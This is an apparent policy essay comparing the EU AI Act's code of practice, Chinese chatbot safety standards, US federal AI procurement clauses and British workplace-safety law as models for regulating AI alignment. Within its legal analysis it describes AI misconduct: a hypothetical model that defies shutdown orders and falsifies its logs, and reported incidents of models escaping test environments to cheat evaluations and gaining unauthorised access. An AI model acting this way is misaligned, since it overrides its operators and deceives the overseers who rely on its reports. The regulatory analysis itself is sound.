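Article 56 required the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, to encourage codes of practice giving more detailed guidance on the obligations in Article 55. The deadline was 2 May 2025, and the Commission could write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by August, according to the original text on ai-act-law.eu. Independent experts wrote the code over nine months, taking comments from developers, civil society groups and other specialists. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the publication date as 10 July 2025. The code was two months late, but the experts still worked much faster than the standards committees, partly because they did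 not need a consensus.

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter deals with Article 55.

### What following the code achieves

A developer may rely on the code to show that it complies with Article 55. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate for this. But the code creates no presumption of conformity, so the Commission still judges each case. Following the code is good but not conclusive evidence of compliance, and a developer gains nothing by signing it and then ignoring it. Article 55 lets developers rely on a code only until a harmonised standard is available.

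Signing the code also has practical advantages. The Commission has said that it will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, and that it may take those commitments into account when setting fines. Developers that do not sign can expect more requests for information.

A developer that refuses the code still has to obey Article 55. It must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the European Commission to assess, and the Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that this applies to any provider that chooses not to adhere. The developer therefore has to explain its own method. Before upholding a fine, a court might still require the Commission to prove a breach, but a developer that could not describe an adequate method would be in a weak position.

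Until 27 July 2026, the Commission could also have approved the code and given it "general validity" throughout the EU. The effect was unclear, but it might have made the code the only acceptable way to comply. The amending law that postponed the high-risk duties, available on EUR-Lex, removed this power. The Commission can still reject a developer's alternative method as inadequate.

The Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories without any exclusions. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the large Chinese developers, are not on the list.

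Meta refused to sign the code. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Euronews, 2025) quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, as saying that the code created "legal uncertainties" and went far beyond the Act. He had a point about scope, since the code contains dozens of measures and Article 55 is only a few lines long. But a company that rejects the code has only those lines to go on, so refusing probably leaves it less certain about what the law requires.

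### Misalignment as something to investigate

The European Commission's safety and security chapter addresses alignment in two of its appendices. Appendix 1.3.2 lists tendencies of a model that could create systemic risk. "Misalignment with human intent" and "misalignment with human values" come first, and the code gives disregard for fundamental rights as an example of the latter. The list also includes discriminatory bias, resistance to having its goals changed, and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties that a person in a similar position would have. It therefore covers intent, values and the law itself, which are three of the possible targets for an alignment law. The drafters did not have to choose between them because the code does not use any of them as a test that a model must pass.

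Appendix 1.4 lists four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and the code lists misalignment with human intent or values as one possible cause.

This requires a developer to look for misalignment, but not to guarantee an aligned model. A developer could release a model with several of the listed tendencies and still comply if it had reduced the resulting systemic risks to an acceptable level.

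The code also leaves out a lot of ordinary misalignment. It applies to models, not to the products that other companies build with them, although a developer must consider how customers are likely to use its model. If the invoice agent forged a few hundred court summonses, this would hardly have a significant impact on the EU market. The AI Office would have a better case if the same tendency appeared in a model that ran millions of agents. Flattery would be even harder to bring under Article 55, unless it manipulated people on a very large scale.

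### Following one test result through the code

Suppose a developer is preparing to release a model for office work. Testers give it 2,000 simulated jobs and order it to stop halfway through each one. It carries on in 12 of them, and in some of these it edits its activity log to show falsely that it stopped. Its users wanted it to stop, so it is misaligned with their intent.

A signatory that skips one of the code's measures may still comply with Article 55 in some other way. But it can no longer rely on the code in its defence on that point, and the AI Office can treat the omission as evidence of a breach. This could happen at any stage between the discovery of the problem and the final report.

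**Identification.** The developer must assess loss of control, however unlikely it considers the risk. It must also write scenarios of how harm might occur, such as the model continuing to send bank transfers after an accountant has cancelled them. If its files contain no assessment of loss of control, or no scenario in which the model ignores an order, the Office could find a breach just by reading the files.

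The developer must then analyse how likely and how serious the problem is. Its tests must be at least "state of the art", which the code defines as the forefront of research and technology, beyond accepted best practice. They must resemble the conditions in which customers will use the model, and the developer must try to prevent the model from deceiving its testers. The testers need enough time, which the code suggests is at least 20 working days for most tests. They should also have access, where appropriate, to the model's written reasoning and to the version with the fewest safeguards.

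Independent outsiders must also test the model, unless it is at least as safe as one the developer has already assessed or the developer has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The Office could find a breach if the developer never looked for outside testers or gave its own team only three days to test the model. It would find it harder to prove that a test was badly designed, since experts might disagree. The final risk estimate can be a single word, such as "moderate".

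**Acceptance.** Next, the developer compares the results with criteria it wrote itself. For each of the four named risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must explain why its criteria keep the risk acceptable, and add a safety margin in case the tests missed something. If its criteria rule out release and it releases the model anyway, the Office has a straightforward case. The Office could also object that the margin was too small or the explanation inadequate, but it would have to persuade a court that its judgment was better than the developer's.

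**Mitigation.** If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must hold the model back or restrict it, add safeguards and assess it again. It might train the model on thousands of examples of stopping when told to, and then find that the model disobeys in only one run out of 2,000. The improvement could be real, or the model could have learned to recognise the test. The code partly addresses this problem by requiring the developer to describe the limitations of its safeguards, for example that training on bad behaviour can make later instances harder to spot. The Office could find a breach if the developer did not repeat the assessment or relied on a safeguard that users could easily switch off.

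**Reporting.** The developer must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market, although a developer acting in good faith may send an interim version and finish the full report up to 15 working days later. The report must justify the release and state the foreseeable conditions in which the justification would no longer hold. It must also explain how the developer intends the model to behave, including which principles the model should follow and how it should rank conflicting instructions. The Office can therefore compare the model's conduct with a written description of what the developer intended, which a judge applying the example duty would not necessarily have.

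The report must include all relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen examples from each test. Five random runs would include one of the 12 failures only about 3% of the time. But the developer must also supply any run that materially helps to explain a risk, so it would have to include the falsified logs. If it left them out and the Office later obtained the full test records, the omission would probably be the easiest breach to prove.

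After release, the developer must update its report if something seriously undermines the justification for releasing the model, and usually every six months for its most capable models. If the model contributes to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the developer has two days after learning of the model's involvement to send an initial report. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. Reporting an incident does not count as admitting wrongdoing.

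### Whether developers choose their own pass mark

One objection to letting developers write the acceptance criteria is that they would be judged by standards they set themselves. One developer might treat the risk as unacceptable if a model can disable its monitoring in more than 5% of attempts, and another might set the limit at 0.1%. If both of their models succeed in 1% of attempts, only the first developer can release its model, even though both have followed the same code.

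The code restricts this freedom. A developer must put its criteria in a safety framework, its written plan for managing severe risks, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five working days of approving it. The framework must be state of the art. The code's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations. With so few, officials can compare all the frameworks, and a developer whose limit was fifty times looser than a competitor's would need a good explanation for the difference.

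This comparison works less well if all the developers relax their limits together. The code does not forbid this, although each developer would have to record what it changed and why. The AI Office could still argue that the remaining risk was too high under Article 55, because following the code does not conclusively prove compliance. But neither the Act nor the code gives a figure for acceptable risk, so the Office would find it easier to defend an order to add safeguards than a large fine.

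The criteria have another weakness that is specific to alignment. A developer must define its tiers by a model's capabilities, but including the model's tendencies is optional. The developer could therefore release a model that often tries to escape human control, because it judges the model too weak to succeed. This may be reasonable, since a model that cannot disable its monitoring is less dangerous than one that can. But the developer would be relying on the model's inability to escape, and would have to notice in time when a later version became more capable.

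The objection is therefore largely correct about who sets the limit. The code helps mainly by making each developer commit to a limit in writing before release. Officials may then be able to show that a developer exceeded its own limit, even if they could not say how much misalignment is too much.

### The AI Office's powers and first actions

Article 55 began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate developers, order changes or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Postponing the high-risk rules did not affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

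These powers suit a duty to investigate misalignment fairly well. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a note by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, reports that the Office can demand information and documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require a developer to correct a problem or reduce a risk. It can also impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. According to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), a Commission spokesman said in September that the EU could also restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases".

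The Office may not have enough people to use these powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff a few days before enforcement began. If 15 companies have obligations under Article 55, that is fewer than three people for each, and a single company may release several models a year. The experts who drafted the safety chapter wanted 100 people in the Office's AI safety unit. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The amended Act promises the Office "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the EU's budget procedure. The Commission was adding staff when enforcement began, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

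The Office began by sending providers formal requests for information, the first of which Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates to 24 August 2026. Mätzler notes that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web reports in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) that more than 30 companies received requests. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help it find out about test results that a developer left out of its report.

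Two of the companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, had to answer questions about specific incidents. OpenAI had confirmed in July that two of its models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Office sent its requests because it considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president responsible for technology, said that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. The code describes specific precautions on each of these subjects, so the Office can compare the companies' answers with it. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026)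 still listed the questioning of the two companies among the main developments in enforcement.

Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they are put on the market, so both incidents are hard to classify if the models were not yet on sale in the EU. The Commission declined to say which versions were available there. But Article 55 expressly covers risks that arise from the "development" of a model, and the code calls for developers to manage risks both before and after release. If the Commission's reading prevails, it could ask whether OpenAI had assessed the risk of an agent escaping from a test and had taken adequate precautions, without having to prove that the agent was misaligned.

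## Value clauses already turned into tests: China and US federal contracts

The EU's code of practice requires developers to look for misalignment but sets no passing score for models. China's government sets passing scores for chatbots on tests of whether they respect values it chose. The US government has put values into its contracts for AI systems, so far without passing scores. In both China and the US, officials started with a clause about as open-ended as the example duty and then had to decide how a company would show that it had complied.

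### From "core socialist values" to 31 risks

Article 4 of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires generative AI services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". The Communist Party officially lists twelve, including prosperity, democracy, patriotism and friendship. It seems hard to test a chatbot for a value like friendship, but the same paragraph also prohibits specific content, such as incitement to separatism, obscenity and material that harms the nation's image. Four more paragraphs cover discrimination, commercial ethics, other people's rights, and the accuracy of answers.

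The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) turns Article 4 into a checklist. This national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has been in force since 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks in five groups, which roughly match the article's five paragraphs.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
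| Content against core socialist values | 8 | Inciting separatism, harming the national image | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender or age | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, revealing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, breach of privacy | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services such as medical information | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers | 20 |

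Almost none of the twelve values remain in this list. A chatbot satisfies the first group by avoiding eight kinds of content, whether or not its answers make people friendlier or more democratic. The standard does even less to ensure that answers match the user's intent. It requires companies to take technical measures for this, but assessors check only that the measures exist.

### One assessment with numbers

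A company in Shanghai that wants to release a chatbot must first write at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. It writes another 500 that the chatbot should refuse, such as requests for terrorist propaganda, and 500 that it should answer, so that a chatbot can't pass by refusing everything. The questions it should answer must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health. The company has to update all three question banks at least once a month.

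Assessors then draw random samples. The pass marks below apply to the smallest samples allowed, and the results are invented.

| Test | Sample | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks, judged by people | 1,000 | At least 900 (90%) | 938 |
| Answers free of all 31 risks, judged by software | 1,000 | At least 900 (90%) | 921 |
| Refusals of questions it should refuse | 300 | At least 285 (95%) | 291 |
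| Refusals of questions it should answer | 300 | At most 15 (5%) | 24 |

The chatbot fails because it refused too many legitimate questions, and it must pass every test. The company loosens its filter. Wrongful refusals fall to 13, but the chatbot now refuses only 281 of the questions it should refuse, so it fails again. It has to learn to distinguish a question about the geography of Xinjiang from a request for a separatist slogan. After more training, it refuses 288 of the questions it should refuse and 11 legitimate ones, and passes this part of the assessment. Other parts cover the training data, the people who label it, and the handling of complaints.

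The 90% mark is a requirement in the main text, but the two marks for refusals appear only in an appendix labelled "for Reference". The whole document is formally a recommended standard, as the "T" in its number indicates.

A chatbot can reach the overall score of 90% while failing every question on some risks. If the company writes exactly 2,000 questions and only the minimum on the seven risks to other people's rights, those risks account for 140 questions, or about 70 in a sample of 1,000. A chatbot that defamed someone or leaked private information in all 70 answers could still score 93%. The eight political risks account for at least 400 questions, or about 200 in the sample, so a chatbot that got all of those wrong would fail.

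The pass mark is a fixed rule, but grading the answers means applying a legal standard, which takes judgment. Somebody has to decide, for example, whether a joke about the Chinese economy harms the national image, and the Chinese standard leaves each company to write its own procedure for recognising the risks. Companies may also train a model on a bank of risky questions and then test it again. The Chinese standard does not require the two sets of questions to differ, so a model could do well because it was trained on the test questions, as happened with the developer that trained its model on a published list of dangerous requests.

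### Registration before release

The test matters because a company that cannot register its chatbot cannot lawfully launch it. Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which covers most public chatbots. One stated purpose of the national standard is to support this process. Officials therefore do not have to prove that a chatbot has bad values. They can withhold registration until the company satisfies them, and the company can lose customers to competitors in the meantime.

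The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism* reports that an April 2023 draft of China's generative AI rules threatened fines of up to 100,000 yuan, about $14,000, and that the final version dropped them. The draft also required companies to meet its goals in every case, while the final text more often requires "effective measures". This change moves the rules from a duty of result towards a duty of conduct, though the paragraph on core socialist values has no such qualification. Under Article 21, authorities can still apply penalties from other laws. Where those laws set no penalty, authorities can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

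Published pass marks do not guarantee that officials will explain their decisions. In 2024, an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* that the company had failed its first review for reasons that were unclear. It asked its peers for advice, guessed at what to change, and passed the second time. The process took months. This happened before the national standard took effect, although a standards committee had already published an earlier version of the requirements. If officials still refuse registration without giving reasons, a company can score 95% on its own questions, be refused, and not know what to fix.

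The Chinese government justifies the scheme by saying that new risks made a safety baseline urgent. The scheme also has advantages over a bare duty to uphold values, because companies can test themselves before they apply, and the cap on wrongful refusals discourages them from silencing their chatbots on every awkward subject. The obvious objection is that the scheme is censorship, because "harming the national image" can cover accurate criticism of the government, and the eighth political risk is any other content that laws and regulations prohibit. In its introduction to the English translation of the standard, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University also questions how far China can enforce the stricter measures when its AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

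### "Truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in US contracts

Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025 and the Federal Register published as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), requires agencies to buy only large language models (the kind behind chatbots) that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". Under the first, truth-seeking, a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under the second, ideological neutrality, developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

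The order's justification is that the government should not buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology, such as one that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in its pictures. The order also states that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. A rule limited to government purchases is easier to defend legally than a law for everyone, because a customer may normally choose what to buy. A statute requiring every American chatbot to be neutral would face the free speech objections that xAI raised against Colorado.

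The budget office supplied the details in December 2025 in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The office told agencies to put the principles into new contracts and to update their purchasing procedures by 11 March 2026. Every vendor must provide an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its known risks, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. Agencies can also ask for the developer's standing instructions to the model, its content filters, the results of bias tests, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. The memorandum expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

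It contains no pass mark. The order had told the budget office to avoid over-prescription and to let vendors be transparent about ideological judgments by disclosing documents such as those instructions. A developer could therefore build in a political judgment, disclose it, and still have a good argument that it complied. In practice, much of the neutrality principle has become a duty to disclose documents, which an agency can check much more easily than neutrality.

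The Department of Energy went further. Its letter to contracting officers, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), includes a clause requiring contractors to test for political bias and recheck compliance every year. One suggested method is the prompt pair. A tester might send a model 200 requests for speeches praising Republican politicians and 200 otherwise identical requests for speeches praising Democrats. If the model refuses 6 of the first and 22 of the second, it treats the parties differently, but the clause does not specify how large a gap counts as "systematic" bias. The clause also leaves unclear who writes the tests, which it describes as "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites".

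A deeper problem is that the clause's two principles can conflict. A model's default answers must not disadvantage any "political party, ideology, or viewpoint", but a truthful answer about whether vaccines cause autism disadvantages the viewpoint that they do. A sensible official would not call that a breach, though the wording leaves the decision to them.

### From "ensure" to "reasonable efforts"

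The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing programmes for the whole federal government, drafted its own clause three times in 2026. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the first two drafts. The March draft required contractors to "make commercial efforts to ensure" that a model complied with the principles. The June draft said only "ensure", which looked like a duty of result. GSA could also run unannounced tests and keep its benchmarks secret until it cited bias as a reason to act against a contractor.

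The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' group, argued in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that companies that only use or integrate someone else's model generally cannot guarantee its neutrality. EPIC (2026) and three other civil liberties groups objected to the clause for different reasons, calling its principles "ill-defined".

GSA gave way on most of this. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the version that became mandatory on 19 October requires "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model to prioritise accuracy and objectivity. It drops the ban on partisan judgments and most of the language about unbiased principles. Within seven months, an agency with strong incentives to please the White House had tried a duty of result and replaced it with a duty of conduct.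 That is a useful precedent for drafting an alignment law, even if vendors' bargaining power explains some of the change.

The new clause still lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content". In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation worries that the phrase could mean very different things to different people, and that officials could use it to reject vendors whose content they dislike. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, thinks the changes show that the original requirement was technically and contractually "unworkable". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the new clause leaves some room for political pressure, but less than before.

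The military has kept the original wording. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a 20 October memo that requires compliance with the White House directives and gives buyers template language for enforcing the principles. Two vendors selling the same model to different parts of the government may therefore owe different duties.

### Termination in place of a fine

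An agency that finds a breach normally starts with a notice. Under the Energy Department's clause, the contractor then has a set period to submit a plan and correct the problem at its own expense. If it fails, the department can withhold payment, switch off functions, record the failure for future contract decisions, and terminate the contract. The executive order also makes the vendor pay for removing its model. GSA capped this cost at 25% of the affected order's value, so a vendor terminated for cause on an $8 million order would owe at most $2 million.

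Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) warns that vendors could be excluded from federal contracts and could also face liability under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from a company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment. A vendor that certified its model as neutral while hiding contrary test results would be at much greater risk than one that had honestly misjudged its model.

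There appear to be no public reports of an agency terminating a contract for breach of the principles between March and early December 2026. The best-known AI contract dispute of the period was about military use of Anthropic's model Claude, not the principles. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. GSA then removed Anthropic from its contract programmes, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026).

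FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reports that a federal judge found the government's actions "illegal and baseless" in August. A federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law in September, and that ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The government never had to show that Claude was untruthful or biased. Most federal contracts also let the government terminate for convenience, without any breach. A large customer can usually find an easier way to drop a vendor than proving that its model has the wrong values.

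### Approval, contract and penalty

The Chinese and American schemes avoid, in different ways, much of the difficulty of proving a breach. A fine under the example duty would not avoid it.

| | Approval before release | Contract | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must make the first move | The company, by satisfying officials | The agency, by giving notice of a breach | The authority, by proving a breach |
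| Who has to comply | Every provider of a covered service | Vendors that want the government's business | Everyone the law binds |
| What failure costs | Delay, or no launch | A lost contract and removal costs | A fine |
| Main weakness | Officials can refuse without clear reasons | The buyer can impose its politics | A court may find the clause too vague |

Approval is the most powerful of the three because it can stop a model before anyone uses it, but it requires a test that officials can apply to every model. Companies then work towards passing that test. In China that means avoiding 31 kinds of content, and in the United States it mostly means producing documents. Both results have some value, but they are not the friendship or truth a regulator may have wanted.

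On paper, China has kept its general duty in force alongside the test, as Britain's financial regulator did with its Principles. Article 4 still applies to a chatbot that has passed its assessment, so a company that scored 95% could still be ordered to suspend its service, which leaves the uncertainty that the test was meant to remove.

The choice of test would matter even more for an AI agent. China's question banks are designed to test what a model writes, draws or says. The invoice agent that forged court summonses might answer all 2,000 questions acceptably and be registered. A government department that had bought the agent could simply cancel the contract. But a small business that used it would depend on a regulator that could impose penalties, and the regulator would have to prove its case.

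## "So far as is reasonably practicable": the workplace safety duty

Britain has enforced a general safety duty for half a century, and its regulator usually wins prosecutions. The *Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974* requires every employer to ensure, "so far as is reasonably practicable", the health, safety and welfare of its employees. A parallel duty protects other people the business may put at risk, such as customers and passers-by. Neither duty specifies hazards or precautions, so the same wording applies to a chemical plant and a nursing home.

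The example duty also uses the verb "ensure" and is about as broad. However, people largely agree on what an injury is but disagree about what counts as misalignment. The 1974 Act is therefore more useful for showing how a court can decide whether somebody has done enough to prevent an outcome than for defining the outcome.

Elliott and Appleby, in *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, credit the Act with much of the fall in deaths at work, from more than 650 a year when it became law to fewer than 200 when they wrote. They acknowledge that social and economic trends may have contributed. Britain also lost many of its mines and much of its heavy industry in that time, so it is hard to estimate how much of the fall the Act caused.

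### Weighing the risk against the cost

The courts had interpreted "reasonably practicable" long before 1974. *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949) was a civil claim over the death of a miner in an underground roadway that collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that a mine owner must put the risk on one side of a scale and the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", on the other. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, guidance from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, still uses this definition. An employer may leave out a precaution only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", which HSE treats as meaning the same thing.)

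UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft of HSE's advice on these calculations circulated by Britain's pipeline operators, turns the test into a formula. A measure is not worth taking if its cost divided by its benefit is greater than a "disproportion factor", which starts at 1 and increases with the size of the risk, among other things.

Suppose a factory press has a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of killing its operator and will run for 20 years. The expected number of deaths is 0.01. A new guard would remove 90% of the risk, preventing 0.009 deaths. If the factory values a prevented death at £2 million, an invented figure, the guard's benefit is £18,000. The guard costs £60,000 but will save £6,000 in repairs. Under HSE's guidance for major hazards, *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, employers subtract such savings, so the net cost is £54,000, or three times the benefit.

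The guard costs three times as much as its benefits are worth, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it. Under *Edwards*, the employer must still fit it unless the disproportion is "gross". If disproportion becomes gross at a ratio of 2, the employer can leave the guard off, but if it becomes gross only at 10, leaving it off is a crime. HSE has no algorithm for setting this threshold and notes that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what factors to consider. The threshold rises with the risk.

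The arithmetic is therefore less exact than it looks, but it is enough to decide many cases. The employer would have no argument for leaving the guard off if it cost £10,000, and hardly any court would require it if it cost £2 million. The method also requires rough estimates of how likely an accident is and how much the guard would help. A factory can make both from its own records and those of other factories with similar presses.

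### Proving a breach when nobody knows the cause

In 2003, Shaun Riley was driving a dumper truck on a building site when it tipped over and buried him under its load of soil. Nobody saw the accident or established its precise cause. The law firm CMS, in *R v Chargot*, recounts that investigators found Riley had not been wearing a seat belt, his employers had not trained him, and nobody had carried out a risk assessment. HSE successfully prosecuted two companies and a director. The director had to pay a £75,000 fine and £100,000 in costs.

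In *R v. Chargot* (2008), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected the defendants' argument that the prosecution had to identify and prove the specific acts or omissions that broke the law. The Act requires a result, and the prosecution has to prove only that the employer did not achieve it, by showing that somebody was exposed to a risk. The employer must then prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. Lord Hope said that when a worker has been hurt, the facts will usually "speak for themselves".

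If nobody has been hurt, the prosecution has more to prove. Lord Hope said that it must identify the particular risk and prove how the employer breached its duty. It must also show that the risk was more than trivial or fanciful. He cited the case of a headmaster whose pupil had fallen from a playground step, with tragic consequences. The Court of Appeal had set aside the headmaster's conviction because there was no evidence that the school had exposed the child to a real risk.

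*R v EGS Ltd* (2009) shows how little the prosecution may need to prove after an accident. A nine-year-old boy visiting his grandparents reached through a gap beside an electric gate and pressed the exit button on the other side of the pillar. The gate opened and crushed him. EGS had installed the electrical parts. The trial judge stopped the case on this charge, partly because he thought the prosecution had to show that a reasonable company would have recognised the danger. Installers commonly put the button on the inner face of the pillar, and no technical standard forbade it.

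The Court of Appeal ordered the trial to resume. It held that a child's ability to reach the button and open the gate was enough by itself to require an answer from the company. The prosecution did not have to prove that EGS caused the death, because the offence is exposing people to risk.

Later judgments gave more weight to whether a danger was foreseeable. In a civil case about deafness among knitting workers, the Supreme Court held by a majority that foreseeability is relevant to whether a workplace is "safe" under an older factories law, as Local Government Lawyer reports. The Court of Appeal then accepted in *R v. Tangerine Confectionery* (2011) that foreseeability is relevant to whether a risk exists, though the prosecution need not show that the particular accident was foreseeable. Foreseeability also matters to the employer's defence. According to CMS's *Health and Safety at Work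 Act*, the Court of Appeal held in the HTM case that it is relevant to how likely a risk was to materialise, and therefore to the *Edwards* weighing.

### Whether the reversed burden is fair

Section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* puts the burden on the employer, stating that "it shall be for the accused to prove" that doing more was not reasonably practicable. The employer need only meet the civil standard of proof, but a jury that cannot decide whether the employer has done so must convict, whereas in most criminal trials an undecided jury would have to acquit.

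In 1975 a Member of Parliament asked the government to put the burden of proof on the prosecution instead. The minister Harold Walker refused, reasoning that defendants would already have considered, as part of their duty, which precautions were practicable (Hansard, the parliamentary record, 18 February 1975). The objection came up again after the Human Rights Act let British courts apply the presumption of innocence in the European Convention on Human Rights. In *HSE v. Klockner*, according to CMS's *Health and safety prosecutions*, a judge rejected the reversed burden because failing to take reasonably practicable steps was the "very essence" of the offence.

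The Court of Appeal took the opposite view in *R v. Davies* (2002). Davies ran a plant hire firm, and a reversing digger had crushed one of his subcontractors to death. The court accepted that section 40 makes "some inroad" into the presumption of innocence, but held that the inroad was justified, necessary and proportionate. Its reasons appear in *R v AH Ltd* (2021), a later decision of the same court:

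- The Act regulates people who have chosen to run a business, probably for gain, and who must accept the controls that come with it.
- The prosecution still has to prove that the defendant owed the duty and that the safety standard was not met.
- The defence should not be hard to prove, since the relevant facts are within the defendant's own knowledge.
- If the prosecution had to disprove the defence, trials would turn on what the regulator thought the defendant should have done. In complicated cases, only the defendant might have the necessary expertise.
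- The defendant did not face prison.

The last reason no longer holds, because in 2008 Parliament introduced prison sentences of up to two years. The House of Lords knew about the change and still approved *Davies* in *Chargot*.

In *AH Ltd*, a nursing home and its director renewed the challenge after scalding bathwater killed a resident. They argued that the regulator now had ample powers to investigate and that both sides normally called expert witnesses anyway. They also pointed out that prosecutors have to prove dangerous driving in the ordinary way, although road accidents injured about 160,000 people in 2018. The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal because *Chargot* bound it. That settles the law in Britain, but the court did not have to answer the arguments, some of which are strong.

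### A challenge in Luxembourg and a limit in Australia

An EU directive from 1989 requires employers to ensure workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work". The European Commission argued that Britain, then a member state, had not implemented this properly because British law excused employers when precautions were not reasonably practicable. The Court of Justice rejected the claim in 2007. According to the summary of *Commission v United Kingdom (Social Policy)*, the judges held that the directive states a general duty without specifying any form of liability, and does not require liability without fault.

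The chair of Britain's Health and Safety Commission welcomed the result in HSE's *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007), though the victory was narrower than that title suggests. McDonald's *Being reasonable* explains that the European Commission lost because it had not made its argument clearly enough or backed it with evidence, and that the Court's Advocate General had reservations about the British phrase. Still, like the seabed mining opinion, the judgment shows that a duty to "ensure" something need not make a defendant liable regardless of fault.

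Australia's highest court put a limit on the prosecution in the case of Graeme Kirk, a director of a company that owned a farm in New South Wales. Kirk had no farming experience and left the work to an experienced manager, Graham Palmer. In 2001, Palmer was carrying steel on an all-terrain vehicle when he left the farm road for no known reason and drove down a steep slope. The vehicle overturned and killed him. A state court convicted Kirk and the company of failing to ensure Palmer's safety.

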